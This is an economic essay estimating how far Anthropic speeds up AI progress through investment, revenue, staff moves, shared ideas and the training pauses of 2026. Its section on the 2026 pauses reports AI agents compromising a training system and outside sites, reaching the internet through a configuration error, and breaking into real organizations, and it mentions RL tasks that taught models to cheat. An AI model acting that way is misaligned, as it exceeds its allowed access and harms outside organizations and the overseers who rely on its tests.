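Money that suppliers invest in an AI developer tends to come back to them through its purchases. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic spends that on access to Nvidia chips, Nvidia has in effect exchanged chips for shares. Whether this speeds up AI depends on who would have had those chips otherwise. Peterson points out that such investors can gain from the computing they sell as well as from their shares, so they may fund a lab that a purely financial investor would turn down. This is a reason to count more of their money as new investment.

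Suppliers also build things because Anthropic is a customer. After Amazon invested in Anthropic in November 2024, Anthropic made Amazon's cloud business its main training partner, and in 2025 Amazon opened an $11 billion data centre campus for Anthropic. Adding the $11 billion to the rent Anthropic pays for using the campus would count the same money twice, because the rent pays for the campus. Only spending beyond Anthropic's own orders counts as suppliers' investment in response to Anthropic. For example, Amazon's spending would count if it designed its next AI chip sooner because Anthropic had shown that Amazon's chips could train a leading model.

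### Revenue as proof of a market

Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes puts its share of business spending on access to language models at 55 percent, nearly twice OpenAI's. Many of those customers would otherwise have paid a rival lab for its model, but customers who pay only because Claude is good at some task bring new money into the field.

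The larger effect on investment may come from changing what other people believe about AI's profitability. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Before these figures were published, investors could reasonably doubt that selling AI models would ever be profitable. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, argued before the prospectus was public that Anthropic's disclosures would lead investors to revalue the entire sector and would become the benchmark for OpenAI's share sale.

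Such a signal can also reduce investment. PitchBook expected bad news in the prospectus to hurt OpenAI too. Peterson calculates that, with a 15 percent discount rate and a 25 percent cash margin, Anthropic would need about $1.47 trillion in annual revenue ten years from now to justify its May valuation. If it falls well short, lenders may pull back from every lab, and the resulting delay would offset some of the earlier acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that companies may sharply reduce their investments if revenue disappoints. Anthropic's contracts make it harder for the company to cut spending early. It had to pay about 80 percent of the $518 billion in obligations listed in an earlier version of the prospectus, whether or not it used the capacity.

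It is much harder to show that a particular rival spent more because of Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure at a time when Anthropic was ahead. Google had many other reasons to raise the money, including demand from its cloud customers, one of which is Anthropic. If a tenth of the $80 billion (an invented share) were a response to Anthropic's success, that would be 1.1 percent of the four companies' planned spending in 2026, or about one week of acceleration if Google kept spending at the higher level. One estimate that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment depends on the same kind of guess.

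### When money can't buy more chips

According to the filing, Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When supply is this tight, part of any extra spending raises prices rather than adding compute. The jump in chip rental prices in early 2026 is consistent with this.

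The size of this loss depends on how strongly supply responds to price. Let $\eta$ (eta) be the percentage by which the supply of computing power rises when its price rises by 1 percent. Buyers then have to spend about $1 + \eta$ percent more to get $\eta$ percent more computing power, so the acceleration shrinks to

$$\frac{\eta}{1+\eta} \cdot \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln g}$$

A 5 percent rise in spending, at 77 percent annual growth, would give a speedup of 4.5 weeks if prices stayed constant. With a supply elasticity $\eta$ of 1, the speedup falls to 2.2 weeks, and with an $\eta$ of 0.25 it falls to 0.9 weeks. These elasticities are illustrative, but $\eta$ is surely low over a few months because factories and power stations take years to build.

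If the supply of chips is fixed, Anthropic can get another one only by outbidding another buyer. The frontier labs' total stays the same if that buyer is OpenAI, but rises immediately if it is a company that would have used the chip to choose advertisements. Higher prices also mean that rivals get less for their money, so in a shortage Anthropic's spending can slow them down.

Supply can grow over several years, and Anthropic's long contracts may help. Chipmakers hesitate to build factories for a boom that could end before the factories open, and a customer who must pay regardless of use takes on some of that risk. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested in Anthropic's May round, so they have a further interest in its growth. A dollar of Anthropic's orders could therefore speed up AI progress more in the long run than in the short run. How much more depends on whether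 OpenAI, Google and others would have signed similar contracts for the same factories. With demand this high, they probably would have done so for most of the factories.

### What share prices can show

Stock markets react to AI releases within days, which makes them well suited to event studies. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They measured how closely each company's share price followed the growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models, then compared the fifth of companies most exposed to that growth with the least exposed fifth. From the release day to five trading days later, the most exposed shares gained 1.7 percent more. Adjusting for other known influences on returns cut the difference to 0.9 percent, which is only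 weakly significant. The paper also cites an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in which companies whose work was more exposed to AI gained about 5 percent relative to others after ChatGPT launched.

These gains are weak evidence about research spending, because investors seem to have been judging which companies would profit from using AI. The most exposed large company was AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, and the travel company Expedia also ranked high. The average for high-technology companies was close to zero.

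*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at news about Anthropic between January and March 2026, comparing stock returns from the day before each event to the day after. Around the clearest event, on 24 February, shares fell most for vendors whose revenue was most directly threatened by AI-driven modernization. The paper calls this an exploratory illustration. A fall in those shares might mean that customers will spend more on AI instead, but it doesn't show when, or with which lab.

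The release of DeepSeek's R1 model is the best example of a share price and spending moving in different directions. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025, as investors concluded that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Demand for AI chips did not decline over the following 18 months, so an estimate that converted Nvidia's fall into a cut in AI investment would have got even the direction wrong. Taboga also warns that companies reported earnings in the same days, and treats the returns as descriptive rather than as effects of the release.

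Bond yields bear more directly on investment, because interest rates affect the cost of borrowing to build data centres. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied yields in the 15 trading days on either side of 47 model releases. Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models, such as Anthropic's, and rose by about as much around open-weight releases. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would save a company $100 million a year on $100 billion of debt, which is too little to change many building plans. The findings also depend on the assumption that labs choose release dates without regard to anything else that moves bond yields.

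A more basic problem is that trading in existing shares moves money between investors and gives the company nothing. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and when they rose by around 38 percent on their first day, the gain went to the people who had bought them. A high share price makes it cheaper to raise money later, but it can lead to more research only if the company sells new shares and spends the proceeds on research.

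Spending plans would be a better outcome to study. Large technology companies tell investors every quarter how much they expect to spend on data centres, and analysts publish their own forecasts in between. A researcher could compare those forecasts just before and after a major Anthropic release or financial disclosure. But companies update their plans only four times a year, and several labs release models between updates, so it would take years to distinguish Anthropic's influence from everyone else's.

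## Tracing people and ideas

AI labs spend much of their money on researchers, who bring ideas with them and later take ideas elsewhere. Estimates can easily overstate how many researchers and ideas a lab adds to the field. A lab that employs 1,000 researchers hasn't added that many, and a lab that publishes a method first may have been only weeks ahead of somebody else.

### Where the staff would have worked

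To count people properly, sort the developer's technical staff by where they would have worked without it. For each group, compare the share of working time that goes into making AI more capable with the share that would have gone into it in the other job. The number of full-time researchers that the developer adds to capabilities work is

$$N = \sum_i n_i (c_i - c'_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people in group $i$, $c_i$ is the share of their time they spend on capabilities at the developer, and $c'_i$ is the share they would have spent on it otherwise. The table applies this to an invented company.

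| Where they would have worked | People | Capabilities share here | Capabilities share otherwise | Net researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their old job at a rival lab | 400 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −40 |
| A new job at a rival lab | 300 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Another field | 200 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 140 |
| Safety research outside the labs | 100 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 35 |

The company does the capabilities work of 720 full-time researchers but adds the work of only 135 to the field. The first row is negative because the people in it do slightly more safety work than they would have done at their old employers.

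The table leaves out what rivals do about the 700 people they lost or never hired. If they fill half of those jobs with people from other fields, that adds 245 researchers, for a total of 380. Whether they can do so depends on how scarce the required skills are. Many good engineers want to work at a frontier lab, but very few people have run a large training project.

This is another way to estimate the reabsorbed share. With the earlier constant-input formula, a 20 percent share of research input and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, removing the company delays 60 months of progress by 1.2 months if rivals leave the jobs empty and by 3.4 months if they fill half of them. This assumes that rivals take over the chips in the same proportion as the people. These figures replace the earlier estimates for staff and chips and shouldn't be added to them.

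Data on job moves suggest that Anthropic recruits heavily from rivals. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks career histories, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

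Such ratios are a reason to lower the estimate of Anthropic's direct contribution, though people sometimes cite them as a sign of its importance. An engineer who moves there from OpenAI was already doing frontier work. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, so former OpenAI staff could be a small minority at a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

SignalFire's figures predate the summer of 2025, when Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth $100 million or more. Of the first 11 recruits Meta announced to its staff, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, though OpenAI was also much larger than Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said at the time that his colleagues turned such offers down because the best they could hope for at Meta was money, while at Anthropic they might affect the future of humanity.

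People like that matter most to the estimate, because some of them would have refused to work at any other lab. Others in the safety community have encouraged them to join, and the career advice charity 80,000 Hours was still recommending Anthropic to engineers in 2025. But someone who refused Meta's money while working at Anthropic might still have worked in frontier AI if Anthropic hadn't existed, as its founders did at OpenAI before they started it.

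The other job offers that new hires had when they accepted Anthropic's would be much better evidence. Anthropic's recruiters must know about many of these, and a survey could ask about the rest. The jobs people take after leaving Anthropic are a weaker guide, because having worked there gets them offers they wouldn't otherwise have had.

### One team becoming two

The founders' alternative to starting a new company is unusually clear, since they already had jobs at OpenAI. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI*, a question on LessWrong about labs that split in two, gives arguments in both directions. Two groups that used to cooperate now compete, so both may hurry and neglect safety relative to capabilities. But splitting a company may also make its people less productive in total, as in the extreme case where everyone works alone.

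The earlier models give a rough estimate of the lost productivity. Suppose a lab splits into two equal halves that keep everything secret from each other. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, each half progresses at 71 percent of the old speed. If each half's inputs then triple every year, the split sets the frontier back by at most 7.6 months. The 2021 split was much less even, because only a small part of OpenAI's staff left. If those who left made up 10 percent of its research input (an invented figure), the setback is at most five weeks.

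Headcount understates the loss, because the group included Amodei, who was a vice president of research, and other leading contributors to GPT-3. Others left at about the same time. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from spring 2021, Christiano said that many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, which made staying less valuable. He left mainly because he wanted to do more theoretical work on alignment, and he started a research centre outside the labs. Losing one person can also delay another's departure. Christiano said he would probably have left sooner if an earlier departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team.

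The rivalry started early. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, the founders believed they had to leave soon or not at all. Their own scaling laws implied that training a frontier model would keep getting more expensive, and one of them told Hao they were "on a clock".

The LessWrong question also suggests that competition ends open publication sooner, which slows down everyone outside the leading labs. OpenAI did become more secretive. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, while its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, citing competition as well as safety. But Google was a competitor too, and OpenAI had already held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019. Anthropic is therefore responsible for only part of this slowdown, which affects followers more than the leading labs.

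Competition might speed up straightforward engineering but make unexpected discoveries less likely. If so, and if transformative AI still needs a breakthrough, the split could have delayed it. Events since 2021 give this idea little support, because reasoning models appeared during an intense race.

A competing lab might also have formed without Anthropic. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. In 2024 and 2025, other senior people left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. These later companies are weak evidence that another lab would have formed in 2021, though, because they raised money after ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund such labs.

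On balance, the split probably sped up AI progress. The lost productivity set OpenAI back by weeks or perhaps a few months, and five years of extra competition have probably more than made up for that.

### From first release to adoption

An idea speeds up the rest of the field if other labs get it sooner than they would have on their own. If it raises their speed of progress by a fraction $p$, the acceleration is roughly

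$$a = p\,(t_{\text{alone}} - t_{\text{adopted}})$$

For example, if an idea makes progress 2 percent faster and rivals get it six months sooner, it brings later capabilities forward by 0.12 months, or about four days. About 25 such ideas would add up to three months.

Public records usually give only the date of adoption. The table follows three of Anthropic's contributions.

| Contribution | First release | Adoption or similar product | Time between |
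|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 15 December 2022 | Google paper on AI feedback, 1 September 2023 | 8.5 months |
| | | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 24 months |
| Computer use | 22 October 2024 | OpenAI's Operator, 23 January 2025 | 3 months |
| Model Context Protocol | 25 November 2024 | OpenAI, 26 March 2025 | 4 months |
| | | Google, 9 April 2025 | 4.5 months |

Constitutional AI is a training method that replaces some human feedback with feedback from a model. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and training uses these comparisons the way RLHF uses human ratings. Anthropic developed the method to make models safer, but it also reduces the need for human labels, which helps anyone who wants to train a model cheaply.

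The influence is unusually clear here because rivals acknowledged it. Google researchers built on Anthropic's paper and found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarizing text. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it used constitutional AI.

Constitutional AI would probably have appeared soon without Anthropic. By June 2022, OpenAI had trained models to criticize summaries, and that September DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow written rules, with people judging whether it broke them. Somebody only had to combine the two, and the high cost of human raters gave every lab a reason to try. A delay of up to a year seems plausible.

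The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or calendar. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools can take up to 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 implementations if every application and tool supports the same one.

OpenAI had tried to solve a similar problem with ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, so the need was obvious before MCP. Without MCP, a common standard would very likely still have emerged, perhaps after a year or two of incompatible ones. MCP made existing models more useful without making them more intelligent, so most of its effect on transformative AI has to come indirectly, through revenue or better tools for researchers.

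Computer use means that a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic was the first big lab to release it publicly, in a version that worked rather poorly. Google showed a browser agent within two months, and the start-up Adept had demonstrated the same basic idea in 2022. The short gaps between these products suggest that the labs were working on them in parallel, and that Anthropic probably brought computer use forward by a few months at most.

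OpenAI and Google seem to have followed Claude Code's format, but not the models inside it. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes Anthropic's Opus 4.5, combined with Claude Code, as a key moment for programming with AI. It pairs Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out 17 days later. OpenAI couldn't have built a comparable model in 17 days by copying, so it would have reached about the same level on about the same date even if Anthropic had never released Opus 4.5.

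Published ideas may now spread faster than any of these dates imply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. A rival with such a model can check a new paper's claims using very little of its researchers' time. This doesn't help rivals with ideas that a lab keeps secret, so the decision to publish matters more.

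### What Anthropic kept to itself

Reasoning models are the main case in which Anthropic could have revealed something important to other developers. One critic of the company finds that it leaked little about them before OpenAI and DeepSeek had demonstrated the approach. If so, Anthropic's spillover to other developers on the most important new method of 2024 was close to zero.

The silence may mean that Anthropic had a working method and kept it secret, or that it had nothing to leak. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic was among the companies that had found large gains from training models to reason in steps. Users had noticed that the hidden instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, contained markers for private thinking. This shows that Anthropic prompted the model to think before answering, which is much simpler than training it to reason. Some outsiders speculated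 that Anthropic had a stronger reasoning model that it used only internally, but nobody has confirmed this.

The method was already partly known. Researchers had published several papers on this kind of training in the previous year, and rumours about OpenAI's project had circulated for about as long. Once OpenAI showed that it worked, others followed quickly. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* asks how a "scrappy upstart" could catch up within months on techniques that had taken elite researchers years to develop.

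Second Thoughts describes DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, as an attempt to catch up with that model. DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after o1-preview. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek didn't exist as a company when GPT-4 appeared, so part of the 21 months went into building a lab. Still, a lab that already has a good base model can apparently copy a new training method very fast. This makes it valuable to keep the method secret, but hard to benefit from the secrecy for long once the result is public.

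Some of Anthropic's secrets have also leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that a data leak had revealed the existence of Mythos, which Anthropic then confirmed. Rivals learned of it 12 days before the official announcement, but only that a much better model existed. A second leak was more useful to imitators. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, including unreleased features. Competitors could read how a successful coding agent manages its work, though the leak didn't include the model or how Anthropic trained it.

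### Do people who took advanced AI seriously set its direction?

People also carry ideas too general to count as secrets. The most important is the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is achievable and worth building now. Members of the safety community held this belief long before most researchers did. In July 2026, several of them argued online about how much AI progress they had caused.

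The argument goes back to the 2021 question-and-answer session. Christiano, who later guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by only days, said that even if he tried full-time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but that he was a much larger part of the safety work that would be lost if AI arrived sooner. Both sides in 2026 attribute a well-known reply to Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organization METR. The reply is that if the safety community is broadly right, its members understand something about the future of AI that other researchers have surprisingly got wrong, so they may be able to contribute "as much as a much larger fraction of the field".

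Suppose the safety community makes up 1 percent of AI researchers. If each member contributes as much to progress as 10 ordinary researchers, the community accounts for about 9 percent of progress. If each contributes as much as two, it accounts for about 2 percent. The two sides in 2026 disagreed mostly about this multiplier and whether it had fallen.

One participant thought that it had. When few people took AGI seriously, those who did had an unusually large influence, and some of them helped create the leading labs. The participant thought Barnes's prediction was a good one for 2021. But the idea of AGI is now widespread and many employees of frontier labs accept it, so persuading one more person to work on AI safety should speed up AI much less than it used to.

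The opponent replied that accepting a fashionable idea is different from thinking for oneself. In the opponent's view, most machine learning researchers talk about AGI because it has become respectable, but still don't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously. Independent thinkers, the opponent said, work out what comes next and often go on to build it. The opponent argued that Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff took these possibilities more seriously than their rivals did. The opponent also thought Barnes was now making Christiano's mistake by underestimating how much METR speeds up AI.

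Anthropic's rise fits this explanation, but it fits others too. Its founders had led the work on GPT-3 and knew how to train large models before they raised any money. Meta had nearly as much computing power at the end of 2025 but worse models, which could be due to weaker beliefs about AGI or to worse management. DeepSeek's quick success with R1 shows that outsiders can follow an approach once somebody has published a convincing result, but it doesn't show that they would have come up with it themselves.

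The history of language models at Google suggests that believing in larger models wasn't enough to get them built. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and, according to *Empire of AI*, soon circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind put more resources into them after seeing GPT-3 in 2020. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, then wanted to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, but its leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them. For years, people inside Google knew what to build but couldn't persuade those who controlled the money.

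This supports the opponent's other main argument, that founding a lab must count as capabilities work. Counting research papers or employees would miss a founder's contribution, although a founder who raises the money for a giant training run may accelerate AI more than a hundred researchers who merely believe in it. Anyone estimating the safety community's past effect should therefore include OpenAI and Anthropic to the extent that the community helped create them. Attributing everything those labs achieved to the community would overstate its effect, since their funders and many of their researchers came from elsewhere.

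Another commenter objected that anyone who blames the community for these labs should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. That is a reason to increase the benefit, $B$, but it doesn't change the number of months.

The argument that the idea has become common is fairly strong for an engineer deciding whether to join a lab today, because rivals already believe in AGI and have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on it. It is weaker for someone about to start a lab or a line of research, where a single person can still be hard to replace. Studies of how scientific fields change after a leading researcher dies offer a more reliable way to measure this than anything the two sides cited.

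## Learning from pauses and withdrawals

When a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, the timing is unrelated to how well the rest of the field is doing, so if other people's work changes soon afterwards, the death is probably the reason. Similarly, when an AI developer stops for reasons unrelated to its rivals, what the rivals do next shows some of its effect on them. It doesn't show the full effect, because rivals who expect the developer back within a month won't cancel the data centres they ordered to compete with it.

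### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed down. The drop was largest for those who worked on similar topics to the scientist who died, while having worked in the same place mattered less. This suggests that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas.

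Scientists' output also changes with age and funding, so the economists compared these co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who were still alive. This method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the average outcome in the affected group and $C$ is the average in the comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the affected co-authors go from 4 papers a year to 3.9 while the comparison group goes from 4 to 4.2. The effect is $-0.1 - 0.2 = -0.3$ papers a year, three times the drop that a simple before-and-after comparison would show. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the death.

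In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. In the narrow fields where these scientists had worked, their collaborators published about 20 percent fewer papers afterwards, and everyone else published about 8 percent more. If, for illustration, collaborators had written a quarter of the papers, the field's total would rise by about 1 percent. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists while they were alive.

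So others filled the gap, but with different work. If Anthropic disappeared, its rivals might likewise keep the field's total output up but do different work, which could lead to transformative AI earlier or later than Anthropic's work would have.

The percentages don't carry over to a company. A scientist's death removes one person and leaves the field's other laboratories and funding agencies in place, while closing Anthropic would put thousands of people and many chips on the market. A biologist can enter a new field with one grant, but training a frontier model takes an outsider billions of dollars, so existing rivals would have to fill the role of newcomers. Because those rivals were never Anthropic's co-authors, they would lose less help than a dead scientist's collaborators did. The studies also count papers over many years, whereas the AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks.

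### Finding a comparison for AI labs

If Anthropic paused, the affected group would be OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's other rivals. The comparison group would have to face the same chip prices, investors and regulators but not react to what Anthropic does, and no frontier developer meets both conditions.

A researcher could instead compare two kinds of work inside the rivals, such as coding tools, where Anthropic is strong, and video generators, where it hardly competes. But the rivals can move engineers between the two. Suppose they released 10 coding updates and 6 video updates a month before the pause, and would have released 12 and 8 a month during it if they hadn't reacted. They respond to the pause by moving a few engineers from video to coding, and release 13 and 7 instead. The comparison gives an estimated effect of $(13 - 10) - (7 - 6) = 2$ extra coding updates a month. The pause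 actually led to one more coding update and one fewer video update a month, so the total didn't change.

When no single comparison case is similar enough, economists often use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases. They choose the weights so that the mix follows the affected case closely before the event, then read the effect from the gap that opens afterwards:

$$\text{effect}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

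In this formula $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome for the affected case at time $t$, the $Y_{jt}$ are the outcomes for the unaffected cases, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) used a mix of other Spanish regions to estimate that terrorism reduced the Basque economy's output per person by about 10 percent. They had many years of figures from before the violence, and regions that had largely escaped it. A study of AI labs would have a few models a year from perhaps half a dozen companies, all of which watch one another. Chinese labs might come closest to an unaffected case, but they learn from American models too.

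### The interruptions of 2026

Several frontier developers' plans stopped or stalled between June and October 2026. The table includes pauses in training and testing, measured in days or weeks, and two product decisions. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Cyber evaluations test how well a model can hack.

| Developer and start | What stopped | For how long | When rivals could read about it |
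|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June | Access to Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | Immediately |
| OpenAI, after 20 July | RL on its latest models | 2 weeks | August |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic, 23 July | Cyber evaluations, then riskier RL | Several weeks for the RL | 30 July for the evaluations, 31 August for the RL |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | 25 September |
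| OpenAI, late September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | 28 September |

Three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June and users got the model back the next day.

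The order took effect at once, so rivals had no time to prepare, which makes the suspension useful as an experiment. But it was not fully independent of those rivals, because the government acted after researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it, found a way around Fable's safeguards. The other American labs also lost a competitor on the same day they learned that the government might restrict their own next model. Losing a competitor would make them hurry and the threat of restriction would make them hesitate, and their release dates show only the combined effect. Chinese labs had much less to fear from American restrictions, so comparing their release dates with those of the American labs might separate the two effects.

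Even if the suspension did make rivals hurry, none had overtaken Fable on Epoch AI's index by the beginning of September. Anthropic also got Google, Microsoft and Amazon to help draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The strongest reaction may have come from Britain. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the suspension helped prompt the British government to study the consequences of losing access to American models. A government with that worry may fund its own AI development, and the withdrawal would then add to the race.

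Anthropic was free to continue training throughout those 19 days. The suspension can therefore provide evidence about how rivals respond when a product disappears, but almost none about what happens when research stops.

The two labs' summer pauses interrupted research. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that its agents had compromised it, in the episode that included the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on the models OpenAI planned to release next, and "great cost and delays to frontier research". When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, the two-week pause was over, but its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

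Anthropic paused partly because of the attack that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Two days after the disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records for similar behaviour, found signs of it, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company also paused its riskier RL environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks.

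OpenAI and Anthropic paused training over the same kind of incident in the same weeks, so neither can serve as an unaffected comparison for the other. The hold on OpenAI's largest run was public for its last ten days, but rivals had little chance to react to the two labs' other summer training pauses while those lasted. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's pause as news on 1 September, when most of the RL training had already resumed.

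An earlier slowdown at Anthropic was even less visible. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month to fix tasks that taught models to cheat. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining or RL for a while. Anthropic didn't disclose the freeze until the end of August. Rivals who didn't know about it couldn't respond, so any effect on AI progress came from Anthropic's own lost work. That loss can't have been severe, because Fable ranked first on Epoch's index in June. Fable might have come out sooner or scored higher without the freeze, but training continued on the existing environments, and the repaired ones may have produced a better model.

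### OpenAI in the autumn

OpenAI announced its September pause while it was still under way. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported the decision, which came hours after the company disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In October, OpenAI instead said the immediate cause was a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

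Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. The public announcement came on 25 September, only six days before training resumed. OpenAI may have stopped the affected work first and the rest on the 25th.

The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October, when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on the news could have believed for four weeks that OpenAI was paused, though the pause lasted 11 days at most. A study of how rivals react should use the four weeks, and a study of how much research OpenAI lost should use the 11 days.

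No rival is known to have joined the pause. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, but not until several weeks after OpenAI had resumed. There is also no good evidence that a rival exploited the pause. Google's Gemini 4 models began to appear in mid-October, but the company must have been developing at least the earliest of them well before OpenAI stopped.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to use. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. The model already existed, so dropping the release did not delay the capability itself. OpenAI's next step reached the public with GPT-6.2 Astra. Rivals may have felt less pressure in October than after a launch, or more if they took the report to mean that OpenAI had something powerful in reserve.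 The news also came three days after the announcement of the training pause, so nobody could separate the reactions to the two.

The Los Angeles Times also reported that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. If rivals believe this, they can plan for the next pause, which will make it less useful than the last one for estimating OpenAI's effect on overall AI progress.

### Where the idle chips went

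The best measurement from these months is of how OpenAI reallocated its own chips. On 7 August, the company confined Astra to more secure research systems because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The rise offset about 85 percent of the fall.

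Those figures are consistent only if the other models were using about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra beforehand. In that case, total use in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent. Someone who treated the other models as an unaffected comparison group would calculate an effect of $-59.2 - 17.2 = -76.4$ percentage points, which is much larger than the fall in Astra's own use and doesn't show that the total barely changed. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI during a pause would overstate the effect in the same way if work moved from one to the other.

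The 85 percent describes chips moving within one company, although it resembles the reabsorbed share from the earlier calculations. A lab that pauses normally keeps its staff and chips, so the figure can't be used to predict how much of either Anthropic's rivals would take over if it closed. It does suggest that restricting one model will not leave many chips idle for long.

Research may have slowed even though the chips stayed busy. OpenAI's researchers presumably had reasons to want the chips for Astra, and the replacement experiments may have taught them less. The great delays the company complained of could have occurred with nearly constant chip use if the paused runs were its most valuable. On the other hand, OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But it had acquired many more chips since 2025, and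 the count gives equal weight to trivial and important experiments. All of these figures come from the company, which stands to benefit if the public believes that it took the pause seriously and didn't fall behind.

### Why a few weeks hardly show

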